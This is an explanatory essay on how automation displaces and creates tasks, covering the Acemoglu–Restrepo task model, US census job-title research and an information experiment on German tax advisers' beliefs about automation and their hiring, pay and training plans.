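# Do workers and firms expect automation to remove tasks or create new ones, and how do they respond?

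## Displaced tasks, new tasks and how expectations can change hiring, pay and training

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. It seldom takes over a whole occupation at once, so economists study it at the level of the task, a unit of work that produces something, such as filing a tax return. A job is a bundle of tasks. When a tax office buys filing software, the software takes over some of its workers' tasks, but they still have to talk to clients and may now have to check the software's output.

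Displacement happens when machines take over tasks that people used to do. A new task is one that people did not do before and that exists because of a technology or a rule about it. Examples include checking the return that the software prepares and documenting, where the law requires it, how the software arrived at its figures. Where people do the new tasks better than machines, demand for labour rises, which economists call reinstatement. Demand can also recover without any new tasks, through the productivity effect. If automation lowers costs, the office may charge less, win more clients and need more hours for the tasks that people still do.

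Employers and workers have to guess how these forces will balance in their own trade, sometimes years ahead. What they expect and whether they act on it are empirical questions, but understanding them requires a clear account of how automation affects the demand for labour.

### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, set out a model that much later research builds on. In their example, making a shirt takes spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also design, accounting and sales. They order all such tasks on a line from N − 1 to N by how well people do them compared with machines, with people's advantage growing towards N. Machines can do every task up to a threshold, I, and the model rests on the assumption that firms save money by using them for those tasks. Only people can do the tasks above I.

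Automation raises I. Machines take over the next tasks up the line, and people keep a shorter stretch. New tasks raise N, which extends the line at the top, where people are strongest. (The bottom end moves up by the same amount, so the line always has length one. This is for convenience, and little changes without it.)

Labour's share of income is the part of an industry's earnings that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines. It depends partly on σ, a measure of how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ equals one, labour's share is N − I. In an illustrative case where N = 1 and I = 0.4, workers receive 60% of income. If automation raises I to 0.5, their share falls to 50%. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, it returns to 60%. For other values of σ, the share also depends on wages and the cost of capital, but a higher I still lowers it and a higher N still raises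 it.

A smaller share does not necessarily mean less money for workers. Total spending on labour equals value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) times labour's share. In the example, value added has to grow by 20% to make up for the fall from 60% to 50%. Whether it grows that much depends on how much the machine saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which are just good enough to replace a worker but save little. The saving is larger where wages are high and workers scarce, and they suggest this may explain why automation appears to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States.

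New tasks raise labour's share and output together, so in the model they always increase the demand for labour. This result assumes that people have the advantage in the new task, but some new tasks suit machines better. If a second program checks the first program's output, for example, the checking is a new task but nobody is hired to do it. Much technical progress also changes neither I nor N. A faster machine for a task that machines already do leaves the division of work unchanged and affects labour mostly through lower costs and higher output.

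### The balance in the United States since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo used the model to break down the growth of total US private-sector pay per person into its sources. Their productivity effect is the growth of output per person from any cause, not just automation.

| Average per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total pay per head | 2.5% | 1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
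| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.7% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |

Shifts between industries and changes in relative prices account for the small remainder. In the four decades after the Second World War, displacement and reinstatement nearly cancelled each other out. After 1987 displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed, and by 2017 the gap between them had cut labour demand by about 10%. In manufacturing, displacement alone was about 1.1% a year. Productivity growth slowed over the same decades, which is consistent with the concern about so-so technologies.

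Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of income in American agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. But activity moved into industry, which used more labour, and labour's share there rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, was weaker after 1987.

The two economists estimated these figures indirectly, without counting tasks. For each industry, they took the change in labour's share and subtracted what wages and capital costs could explain. They averaged the unexplained change over five years and treated a fall as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. If an industry automates and creates tasks within the same five years, only the difference appears, so both figures may be too low. Moving work abroad can also look like displacement, and a change in employers'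 power over wages could distort the result. But the unexplained falls were larger in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, and the unexplained change was more favourable to labour where more new job titles and occupations appeared. These patterns make the shift after 1987 much more credible than the exact estimates.

### One office and its 100 hours

Similar arithmetic applies to a single employer. In an illustrative example, an office uses 100 hours of labour a week. Software takes over 40 of them, and checking the software's work adds 10, so the office now needs 70 hours to produce the same output. To get back to 100 hours, it has to produce about 43% more (100 divided by 70). If output grows by 20%, it needs 84 hours.

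Growth of 43% is a lot to expect. Suppose labour is the office's only cost and it passes the whole saving on, so that prices fall by 30%. Selling 43% more at 70% of the old price brings in the same revenue as before, so hours return to 100 only if clients spend as much in total as they did before the price fell. That may well happen with a service that people have been going without. It seems less likely with an annual tax return, which a client needs only once a year however little it costs. One office can also grow by taking clients from its rivals, but that does not increase total demand across all offices.

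Checking adds 10 hours of work but uses up a quarter of the saving, so prices fall by less than they otherwise could and output probably grows less. New tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model improve production, whereas a check that exists only because the software makes mistakes is closer to a running cost.

In the office that grows by 20%, the 84 hours consist of 72 hours of old tasks and 12 of checking. Of the 14 hours it regained after the initial drop to 70, 12 are simply more of the old tasks. An employer who says that software has created work could mean those hours, or the checking, or a person hired under a title the office never used before. People often run these together, and they can occur separately:

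- A new task can sit inside an old job. The tax adviser who checks a program's draft is still a tax adviser.
- A new job title can appear without a new task. The US census added "Technician, fingernail" to its list of titles in 2000, and people had certainly looked after nails for money before then.
- More of an old task, such as more meetings with clients, needs neither a new task nor a new title.

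### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The longest historical record of new work is the US Census Bureau's index of tens of thousands of job titles, which coders use to classify the occupations people write on the census form. When coders repeatedly find a title that fits no entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The 1950 edition added "Airplane designer", the 1970 edition "Mental-health counselor" and the 2000 edition "Artificial intelligence specialist". Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions and estimated that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

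The 60% figure is less certain than it looks. The public census files do not show how many people hold each title, so the team inferred it from the share of titles that are new. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation are new, they assign 5% of its workers to new titles. But a title newly added to the index usually has fewer holders than an old one. For *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), the same four economists obtained what individual respondents had written and matched it person by person. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gives about one in three. The overstatement should shrink as titles age, so there is no simple correction for the 60%, but the evidence that most Americans do work unknown in 1940 is now weaker.

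Only about a third of the workers in those newer titles, or 6% of all workers, had titles that the team linked to technology. The rest had titles such as "Conference planner" or "Drama therapist", which owe more to tastes and incomes.

In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues examined the link with automation by comparing the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed patents as augmentation if they resembled what an occupation produces, such as a method for strengthening fingernails, and as automation if they resembled the tasks its workers perform, such as an automatic mail-processing machine. New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents did not bring new titles, and they reduced employment in the occupations concerned. Automation may still create tasks inside existing jobs. The census index of titles does not record such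 tasks, but researchers have asked Danish workers about them directly. The index does not reliably show losses either, because the Census Bureau does not systematically delete titles that have died out.

New job titles go disproportionately to younger and better-educated people, even within the same detailed occupation. Autor and colleagues (2026) estimate that people with new titles earn about 1.8% more than comparable workers, and about 3.8% more where the title is linked to technology. This advantage is largest for titles introduced since 2000 and has disappeared for those introduced in the 1970s, as one would expect if the extra pay reflects a skill that is scarce at first and then spreads. The people who lose old tasks are mostly not the ones who get the new titles. Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers.

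### Expert and inexpert tasks

Counts of hours or job titles do not show what kind of task has been removed. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins with two occupations that computers changed in apparently similar ways. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

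Their explanation is that a job is a bundle of tasks. A worker has to be able to do every task that machines do not, so the hardest remaining task limits who can take the job. Accounting software removed filing and simple arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more. Inventory systems and handheld scanners removed tracking and price calculations and left counting and stocking shelves, which almost anybody can do, so more people came in and pay fell. Thompson gives MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. Their wages fell and the number of drivers rose.

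To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared descriptions of tasks from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They scored each task by how rare and specialised the words in its description were, a crude measure that does predict pay. Where an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations growing when they gained tasks and shrinking when they lost them. They therefore treat a change in the number of tasks as a change in demand for workers, and a change in expertise as a change in how many people qualify.

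Autor and Thompson's argument is weakest on employment. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it got, rather than because too few people qualified. They rule this out by assumption in their model but concede that it is a plausible alternative.

By this argument, we can't tell much about pay in the example office from the 40 hours of work lost and the 10 gained. If the 40 hours were data entry and only someone who could have prepared the return can check it, juniors lose out and experienced staff become more valuable. If the software does the difficult analysis and checking the return only means ticking boxes, the office can hire people with less training and pay them less.

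### Why people may act before the machine arrives

Hiring and training are slow and hard to reverse. An office that takes on a trainee this year has to guess how much work there will be when the training ends, and a worker who retrains for a trade that then shrinks cannot recover the time. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) criticise most economic models for comparing the labour market before and after a change while leaving out the transition, in which displaced workers go through unemployment, find that their skills do not fit, and move between jobs slowly and at a cost. People who foresee these difficulties have a reason to move early, but they may also have a reason to wait. An office that cannot tell whether it will need 70 hours of work or 100 might leave a vacancy open or fill it with temporary staff.

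Firms can respond by hiring fewer people or people with other skills, and by dismissing staff or letting numbers fall as people retire. They can raise pay or hold it down, train employees for the new tasks or take on fewer trainees, and buy the software sooner than planned. Workers can train, look for another job, change occupation or accept a different wage, and students can avoid the field.

How expectations of automation will affect training is often unclear in advance. Someone who expects to lose routine tasks might train more, to qualify for the expert tasks that remain, or train less, because the skill seems to have no future. Expectations may even help bring about the automation people expect. If students avoid a trade because they expect machines to take it over, its workers become scarce, and Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that scarce labour encourages automation.

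### Information experiments

An ordinary survey can show that firms which expect automation also plan to hire less, but not that the expectation is the reason. Those firms may also be larger, more modern or in trouble. Researchers cannot assign automation to firms at random, but they can change what people know about it. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021) explain in *Designing Information Provision Experiments* that choices depend on preferences, constraints and beliefs, and that giving people a fact can shift their beliefs without changing their actual circumstances. Economists had earlier used this approach to study schooling, since they could not change how much education pays but could tell students about it.

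An information experiment is a survey that gives a fact to a randomly chosen group of respondents. Suppose a researcher asks accountants about the automatability of their occupation, meaning the share of its core tasks that existing technology could do without a person. One accountant answers 30%, which is her prior belief. A random half of the sample then reads that the true figure is 70%. Afterwards, everyone answers another question about automation, which gives their posterior belief, and says what they plan to do about hiring or training. Because the half that read the figure was chosen at random, any difference between the two halves beyond sampling error must come from reading it. If 40% of the informed half and 35% of the other half plan to take a course, the effect is five percentage points.

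Asking for people's prior beliefs matters because the same fact can push them in opposite directions. If accountants read a figure of 70%, those who had guessed 30% have reason to revise upward and those who had guessed 90% to revise downward, so the average change could be near zero even though many people changed their minds. Comparing beliefs before and after also lets researchers measure how far people move. An accountant who goes from 30% to 50% after reading 70% has closed half the gap. Researchers have used such an experiment with German tax advisers, among others.

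The best-known weakness is that respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. A person who reads that machines can do most of her job and is then asked about her training plans can probably guess which answer the researcher wants. Haaland, König and colleagues (2024), in *Information Experiments*, review evidence that the problem is often small in online surveys, but they warn that it varies with the setting and can be serious on sensitive subjects.

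Researchers can reduce or measure demand effects in several ways. They can return weeks later with a seemingly unrelated survey, using a different layout and consent form so that respondents do not connect it with the earlier information. They can make answers anonymous or attach real money to them. They can tell some respondents which answer they expect and see how far the answers shift, which gives an upper limit for the effect. They can also ask people what they think the study is about, since demand effects are less likely when participants cannot identify its purpose, as a World Bank blog post notes.

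A respondent who has just seen "70%" may give higher numbers in later answers (anchoring), so it helps to ask some questions in words or on a different scale. The information may also remind respondents of automation without changing what they believe about it, so researchers can give the comparison group a different fact. Respondents also tend to draw wider conclusions from what they read, which is harder to fix. An employer who learns that software can do most of the tasks in his trade may also decide that prices will collapse or that his competitors are about to buy it, and his hiring plans then reflect all of those beliefs. Researchers can ask about the other beliefs but cannot easily prevent them.

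Even an honest answer about next year's hiring only describes a plan. The strongest check is to link the survey to records of what respondents later did, such as the contracts they signed or the wages they paid. Few respondents are likely to change such decisions to please a researcher. Haaland and colleagues make this point about investors' portfolios, and it applies at least as strongly to employers taking on trainees.

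## German tax advisers: which tasks they expect to lose and which they expect to gain

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) report an information experiment with people who run German tax advisory firms. The researchers chose this trade because much of its work is repetitive, much of it consists of legal text, which suits language models, and official statistics divide its staff into narrow occupations. Tax clerks do bookkeeping, payroll and VAT filing. Certified tax assistants have a further qualification beyond the clerk's. Tax advisers are licensed and usually run the firm, and auditors examine companies' accounts.

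### The survey and its four groups

Every licensed tax adviser in Germany has to appear in an official register, so the team could write to the whole profession. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they sent invitations to more than 80,000 email addresses, with up to three reminders. They then removed retirees, professors, heads of corporate tax departments and people who gave implausible answers, which left 1,736 responses.

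That is about 2% of the addresses. The true response rate is somewhat higher, because advisers keep their title for life and some addresses belong to people who no longer practise. The respondents resemble the profession in age, sex and federal state, but advisers with an interest in AI may still have been more likely to answer. This could bias estimates of what the profession as a whole expects more than it biases comparisons between groups that the researchers formed at random.

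Respondents were 51 on average, and three quarters were self-employed. The median firm had nine employees and revenue of about €1 million. Few firms used AI much at the time. More than two thirds of those with up to three employees never used generative AI, compared with 39% of those with more than ten.

The survey opened with a video of the president of the Federal Chamber of Tax Advisers. He mentioned that ChatGPT had narrowly passed a tax clerk's exam, and wondered whether AI would put the profession out of work or solve its staff shortage. Every respondent saw the video, so even the control group had just heard about automation.

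Respondents then estimated what percentage of the core activities in each of the four occupations machines could take over as of 2024. These were their prior beliefs. A computer assigned each person, with equal probability, to one of four groups:

- The control group saw a chart of their own estimates and nothing else.
- A second group saw their estimates for tax clerks and certified assistants next to the official figures.
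- A third group saw the same comparison for tax advisers and auditors.
- The combined group saw it for all four occupations.

In the three informed groups, the animated chart showed respondents their own estimates first and then the official ones, so that the gap was hard to miss. On the next screen everyone, including the control group, entered all four estimates again without being able to look back at the first ones. They then answered the questions about tasks, staff and money.

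### How the official score works

The official figures come from the Job-Futuromat, a website where school leavers and job seekers can look up about 4,000 occupations. The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, calculates the figures. According to IAB's *Frequently Asked Questions (F.A.Q.)*, each figure is the share of an occupation's core tasks that machines could do.

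Occupational experts first list the core tasks of each occupation, using training regulations and job advertisements. Three coders then independently check whether an existing computer or computer-controlled machine could do each task fully automatically. A task does not count as automatable if a person still has to do part of it. Every core task has the same weight because the institute has no data on how long each one takes (IAB, 2024).

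Some scores rest on very few tasks. Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche (2026), in *Strukturwandel in Thüringen*, an IAB report on the state of Thuringia, compare two kinds of typist. A shorthand typist has two core tasks, general office work and fast shorthand, and scores 100% because the coders judged both automatable. An audio typist, who types up dictation, has four core tasks and scores 50% because the coders judged two of them automatable. If the coders had judged shorthand not automatable, the shorthand typist would also score 50%.

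The table gives the official scores for the four tax occupations, the share of respondents whose first estimate was lower, and the average revision in the group that saw all four figures.

| Occupation | Official score | Respondents below it | Average revision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | +13.1 |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | +12.2 |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | +9.1 |
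| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | +9.3 |

Respondents broadly agreed with IAB about which jobs are more automatable than others, but disagreed with it about how automatable the jobs are. They thought clerks were the most automatable, followed by certified assistants, with advisers and auditors well behind.

### Were the tax advisers wrong?

Brüll and colleagues conclude that employers systematically underestimate how much of their profession's work machines could do. The 99.3% figure for tax clerks is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the official score is 100%. Nobody could guess too high, and a respondent who answered 99% counts as having guessed too low.

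The question could also be read in different ways. IAB counts tasks, but an employer asked how much of a clerk's work is automatable may well think of hours. Suppose machines could do eight of a clerk's ten core tasks, but the other two take up half her week. Her official score would be 80%, but an employer thinking of hours could correctly answer 50%.

A list of core tasks doesn't cover everything a clerk does. Brüll and colleagues consider the 100% figure plausible, since bookkeeping, payroll, VAT filing and record-keeping follow fixed rules and ordinary tax software supported all of them before generative AI arrived. But respondents who explained in their comments why they were still hiring clerks described tax advice as a business about people. Clients want confidentiality and someone who explains things in person. Some hand over a year's receipts in a shoebox for the office to sort out.

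IAB does not treat the score as a forecast either, because it measures only technical feasibility. The institute expects people to keep an automatable task where they are cheaper, more flexible or better at it, or where the law prevents automation. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) found that 24% of German establishments used generative AI in 2025, up from 5% in 2023, so much of what was feasible was not yet in use. Firms also still train clerks. Schambeck (2026) reports 6,549 new apprentices in 2024 on a three-year course. Employers would be unlikely to have taken on so many if they expected software to do all of a clerk's work by the end of the course.

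But the score may be too low for the better-qualified occupations, because it describes the technology of 2022, whereas the respondents were estimating for 2024. Between 2019 and 2022, the average score for occupations that usually require a long university degree rose by almost ten points, to 36%, and IAB names generative AI as the main source of new technical possibilities in those years. AI has become far more capable since, so an up-to-date figure for tax advisers would probably be above 62%.

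The claim that employers underestimate automation is therefore more convincing for advisers and auditors than for clerks. The confusion between tasks and hours applies to advisers and auditors too. But with figures of 62% and 57%, respondents could have guessed too high or too low, and nearly all guessed too low. They did so even for tax advisers, although 98% of them were tax advisers themselves.

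### How far beliefs moved

Brüll and colleagues describe a change of belief with a simple formula, in which *a* is the weight that a person gives to the new figure:

posterior = (1 − *a*) × prior + *a* × official figure

An employer who gives the official figure a weight of 0.2 closes a fifth of the gap between her first guess and that figure. If she first guessed 50% for tax clerks and then reads 100%, she moves to 60%. If she first guessed 80%, she moves to 84%. People who start further away therefore move more. The researchers look for this pattern in the data and call the estimated weight the learning rate.

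For tax clerks, respondents whose first guess was 50% are estimated to end up, on average, at about 52% in the control group and about 63% in the combined group. For a first guess of 80%, the figures are about 78% and 86%. The official score of 100% raised respondents' estimates, but even those who started at 50% moved only about a quarter of the way towards it, so they evidently had their own reasons for not believing it.

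By contrast, the estimated learning rate for beliefs about tax advisers is indistinguishable from zero, and Brüll and colleagues describe these beliefs as largely unchanged. Yet the average estimate in the combined group rose by 9.1 points. This rise is compatible with a learning rate near zero because the rate measures only whether respondents far from the official figure moved more than those close to it. Respondents who were already near 62% raised their estimates by about as much as those far below. People who weighed the official figure against their own judgement would not respond this way. It seems more likely that respondents formed a general impression that automation had gone further than they thought, or that they adjusted their answers because they had just watched an animation showing how low those answers were.

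The two groups that saw only half of the figures gave even odder answers. Among respondents whose first guess for clerks was 50%, those who then read the official scores for clerks and assistants ended up about 3 points above the control group. Those who read only the scores for advisers and auditors, and so learned nothing about clerks, ended up about 12 points above it. Brüll and colleagues take this as a sign that people generalise from one tax occupation to the others. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why the indirect information had a larger effect. Perhaps an employer can dismiss a score of 100% for clerks as absurd, whereas a score of 62% for her own occupation is believable but surprising, and leads her to reconsider the other occupations in her office too.

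### From changed beliefs to other answers

The next step is to find out what else changes when beliefs about automation change. In the simplest case, suppose informed respondents' estimates are ten points higher than the control group's, and the share who name a certain new task is four percentage points higher. If the information affected that share only by changing the estimates, each extra point in the estimates raises the share by 0.4 percentage points.

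The calculation has two stages because four beliefs change at once. Brüll and colleagues first predict each respondent's posterior beliefs from their prior beliefs, their group and the combination of the two. They then relate the predicted beliefs to the answers about tasks, hiring or profits. They report each effect for belief changes equal to the average revisions in the combined group, shown in the table above.

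The method has two weak points. First, it assumes that the official figures influenced later answers only through beliefs about automatability, and not, for instance, by making respondents think about what their competitors would do. Second, it relies partly on differences in prior beliefs, which were not randomly assigned. An adviser who starts at 70% has a higher predicted belief than one who starts at 20%, whichever group they are in. She may also be someone who follows technology closely and would have named more new tasks anyway. Brüll and colleagues argue that recording prior beliefs just before showing respondents the information takes care of such differences, but the second stage does not compare people who started from the same belief.

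### Old tasks and new tasks side by side

Respondents marked the areas of their firm in which they saw potential for automation. On a separate list, they marked the areas of responsibility that automation had created in tax advice. The second list contained quality control of automated results, data protection and compliance monitoring, prompt engineering (writing instructions for an AI system), legal technology (software for legal work, including language models) and an open category. The table shows the share of the control group that marked each item and the paper's estimate of how much a typical change of mind raised that share.

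| | Control group | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing tasks seen as automatable** | | |
| Payroll | 81.55% | +4 to 5 |
| Tax filing | 80.44% | +4 to 5 |
| Tax consulting | 24.72% | smaller, positive |
| International tax advice | 12.55% | smaller, positive |
| Succession advice | 8.49% | smaller, positive |
| **New tasks seen as relevant** | | |
| Quality assurance | 88.54% | +2.8 |
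| Compliance | 54.94% | +1.4 |
| Prompt engineering | 30.83% | +4.8 |
| Legal technology | 25.69% | +3.9 |

In the control group, which was not shown any official figures, about four in five respondents saw potential for automation in payroll and tax filing, the clerks' daily work. Only a quarter saw it in tax consulting, and far fewer in advice on handing a business to a successor. Employers therefore expect machines to take over the routine tasks and leave the advisory ones to people like themselves.

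German tax advisers also expect new tasks, above all checking what the software produces. Largely the same people expect both to lose tasks and to gain them. If 80% of a group mark tax filing as a task they expect to lose and 89% mark quality assurance as one they expect to gain, at least 69% must have marked both.

The estimated effects, such as the one for compliance, need more caution. In all, 1,299 people answered the question about new tasks, roughly a quarter of them in the control group. With a sample this size, a plain comparison between the control group and everyone who received information has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the 1.4-point difference for compliance could easily arise by chance. Brüll and colleagues nevertheless report it as statistically significant. The additional precision can only come from differences in prior beliefs, which were not randomised.

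In *Automation and White Collar Employers*, the public registration of the experiment, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2024) calculated that 400 respondents per group would be enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. That is about ten percentage points for compliance and almost nine for legal technology. All four estimates for new tasks are much smaller than this.

The upward revision of beliefs does not have this problem, because it is large and shows up in a direct comparison of the groups. The estimates for tasks probably combine the effect of the information with a tendency for advisers who consider their work more automatable to name more new tasks as well. Such a tendency would mean that the employers who expect the most automation do not generally expect the profession to run out of work for people.

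### Do the answers show that automation transforms jobs?

Brüll and colleagues go further and argue that employers see automation as changing jobs rather than replacing labour. The Federal Chamber of Tax Advisers (BStBK) similarly tells its members that AI supports and speeds up their work but does not replace them, because the systems can produce false or incomplete answers and the adviser's expertise remains essential. The chamber represents tax advisers and so has an interest in saying this, but its point about errors is sound and fits the large share of respondents who marked quality assurance.

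The experiment gives this interpretation some support. The official figures covered only the automation of existing tasks and gave no hint that prompt engineering or legal technology might grow, so if the estimates are right, respondents drew that conclusion themselves. But because the figures left out new tasks, the experiment cannot show how employers would react to news about them. Showing another group, say, how many hours similar firms spend checking automated returns would have tested this.

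The list of new tasks also influenced the answers. Respondents who might not have thought of prompt engineering on their own saw it listed with three other plausible tasks. Their answers show which of the four areas seemed more relevant to them, but not how many new tasks they would have named without a list. The paper gives no results for the open category.

The question's wording is also a problem. Brüll and colleagues present the answers as expectations, but in the English version of the questionnaire respondents had to say which areas of responsibility "have emerged due to automation in tax consulting", which is about the past. Reading a Job-Futuromat score can't change what has already happened in a firm, but it can change what a respondent notices or attributes to automation. For example, she may attribute a familiar checking routine to automation only after seeing the score.

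Quality assurance, the item that most people marked, is hardly a new task in the sense used here. Tax advisers have always had to check a clerk's work before it went to the tax office. If software prepares the return, they still check it, but for different errors. Brüll and colleagues call quality assurance a core responsibility whose focus is likely to shift towards errors made by AI. Prompt engineering and legal technology are better candidates for new tasks, but only a quarter to a third of the control group marked them.

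The marks on the list also don't show how much work is involved. A firm can mark prompt engineering if one person spends ten minutes a week improving her instructions to a chatbot, or if it has hired somebody to do nothing else. The same is true of existing tasks, where potential for automation in payroll may mean an hour a week or three full-time posts. The owner of the office that loses 40 of its 100 weekly hours to software and gains 10 hours of checking would mark tax filing, payroll and quality assurance. So would the owner of an office that loses 10 hours and gains 40. Their questionnaires would look the same, even though the first office needs fewer people unless it finds a lot more clients, and the second needs more people straight away.

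In their registration, Brüll and colleagues listed a displacement effect and a reinstatement effect as separate outcomes, each covering both tasks and staffing plans. But reinstatement means a rise in the demand for labour, which can't be established by counting the people who consider a task relevant. The researchers came closer when they asked how many planned recruits would work in areas created by automation, and whether employers would reassign or dismiss staff whose tasks software could do. Those questions concern numbers of employees, so they belong with the firms' plans. The researchers did not ask respondents to estimate how many hours of work they expected to lose and how many to gain.

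## German tax advisers: plans for hiring, pay and training, and what they did

Brüll and colleagues showed three of the four groups of respondents the official automation scores, then asked all respondents about staff, money, training and their own careers. They also recorded whether respondents clicked for information about AI tools and whether their firms advertised jobs the following summer.

### Answers about staff and money

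The effects in the table are again for a typical change of mind about automatability.

| | Control group | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned hires by 2027, as a share of staff | 13.58% | none detectable |
| Dismissals by 2027, as a share of staff | 23.05% | none detectable |
| Change in revenue through AI | +12.19% | +1.6 |
| Change in costs through AI | +1.74% | −0.6 (not significant) |
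| Change in profit through AI | +10.35% | +2.6 |
| Change in hourly wages, next 12 months | +6.28% | +0.3 |
| Plans training or investment on automation | 76% | about +5 |
| Plans to use AI tools | 71.15% | +9.4 |
| Sees automation as an opportunity | 71.69% | +5.4 |
| Chance of changing own occupation | 10.96% | +1.38 |

For the median firm, which has nine employees, the control group's hiring plans amount to little more than one new person in three years. Answers varied so much that a plain comparison between the control group and everyone else would reliably detect only a change of about three points or more, almost a quarter of planned hiring. The published estimate is more precise, but as with the new tasks, the extra precision comes from differences in prior beliefs, which the researchers did not randomise. The same is true of the estimates for revenue and wages. In a plain comparison,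 their standard errors would be about 1.9 and 0.5 points, so effects of 1.6 and 0.3 points would not be distinguishable from zero. The evidence for an effect on profit is stronger, because the estimate is about twice its standard error.

The result for hiring also combines beliefs about four occupations, which were not all related to hiring in the same direction. Where the predicted belief about clerks was one standard deviation higher, employers planned to hire 1.6 points less, a statistically significant difference. Higher beliefs about the other three occupations were associated with slightly more hiring. Brüll and colleagues advise against reading any of these figures alone, because the information moved all four beliefs together. Still, employers may have planned for fewer clerks and more qualified staff, with the total unchanged. The questionnaire included a question about planned hires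 in each occupation, which would have settled this, but the paper does not report the answers.

The 23% figure for dismissals is odd, because it would mean that a firm of nine intends to dismiss two people in a trade where Brüll and colleagues describe dismissals as rare. The wording of the question is probably the reason. Respondents entered how many employees they would reassign and how many they would dismiss "if tasks could be replaced by automation", so the 23% describes a hypothetical case. A high official score may persuade an owner that this case is more likely without changing what she would do in it, and her answer would then not reflect the score's effect. The paper does not report how many employees owners would reassign, or how many recruits they wanted for areas that automation had created. Those two figures would have been the best evidence on whether new tasks create demand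 for labour.

Respondents who already used AI regularly lowered both their hiring and their dismissal plans, while the others changed neither by much. Brüll and colleagues infer that firms with AI expect to grow without adding staff in proportion. If so, current employees of these firms would be safer, but people looking for a first job would find fewer openings. Only about 16% of the smallest firms and 24% of the larger ones used generative AI often or always, and they weren't randomly assigned to use it. The researchers also split the sample by firm size, age, legal form and speed of response, and with that many comparisons one difference can easily appear by chance.

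The financial answers look like rough impressions. In the control group, respondents expected AI to raise revenue by about 12%, costs by 2% and profit by 10%. Many may have subtracted the cost percentage from the revenue percentage, but when revenue grows faster than costs, profit has to grow faster than revenue. With those increases in revenue and costs, a firm with revenue of €1 million and costs of €700,000 would see its profit rise by more than a third. Respondents were clearly optimistic, but their profit figure deserves little weight.

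### Revenue per hour

Respondents also estimated how much revenue per working hour would grow in each occupation. The averages in this table cover all respondents, informed or not.

| Occupation | Average expected growth | Estimated effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 26.8% | +7.3 | 4.2 to 10.4 |
| Certified tax assistant | 21.4% | +5.8 | 4.0 to 7.6 |
| Tax adviser | 15.6% | +3.6 | 2.3 to 4.9 |
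| Auditor | 13.6% | +4.1 | 2.8 to 5.3 |

Employers expect the largest gains from workers whose work they consider most automatable. The information changed the gains they expected by a similar proportion in all four occupations, between about a quarter and a third. Brüll and colleagues attribute the gains to clerks serving more clients when they work faster, which brings in more money because the law fixes many of the fees.

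The owners' own figures fit this only in part. If staff worked the same hours and handled more clients, total revenue would grow as fast as revenue per hour. But the information raised expected revenue per hour by 3.6 to 7.3 points and expected total revenue by only 1.6 points. Assuming that respondents had the same period in mind for both, these answers imply that a firm needs roughly 2% to 4% fewer hours. The owners did not report this small displacement effect when asked about staff.

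In a firm of nine people, 4% of the hours is about a third of one job. An owner can absorb that by cutting overtime or letting someone switch to part-time, without changing her answer about hiring. Small firms hire people full-time or at least half-time, so a modest change in the work they need may not show up in their staffing plans for years.

### Why profit expectations rose more than wage expectations

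Brüll and colleagues conclude from the gap between 2.6 points for profit and 0.3 for wages that employers intend to keep most of the gain. They are probably right about the direction, but the questions make the gap look larger than it is. The profit question covered changes due to AI, with no end date, while the wage question covered changes from any cause over the next 12 months. An owner who expects software to increase profits in 2028 has reason to raise her profit estimate but not yet her wage estimate.

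The two percentages also apply to different sums. Suppose an office pays €500,000 in wages and makes a profit of €300,000. An extra 0.3% on wages costs €1,500, and an extra 2.6% on profit brings in €7,800. The owner gains about five times as much as all the employees together, although the percentage increase in profit is about nine times the percentage increase in wages.

Owners might keep the gain for several reasons. Brüll and colleagues note that most tax occupations have fixed pay scales, with some room for bonuses. They also cite research by Rostam-Afschar and Strohmaier on German architects and engineers, whose fees were also regulated. When those fees unexpectedly rose by 10%, employers' own income rose by 8%, but their employees' wages did not rise. An owner who has just read that machines can do all of a clerk's core tasks may also see less need to outbid other firms for clerks.

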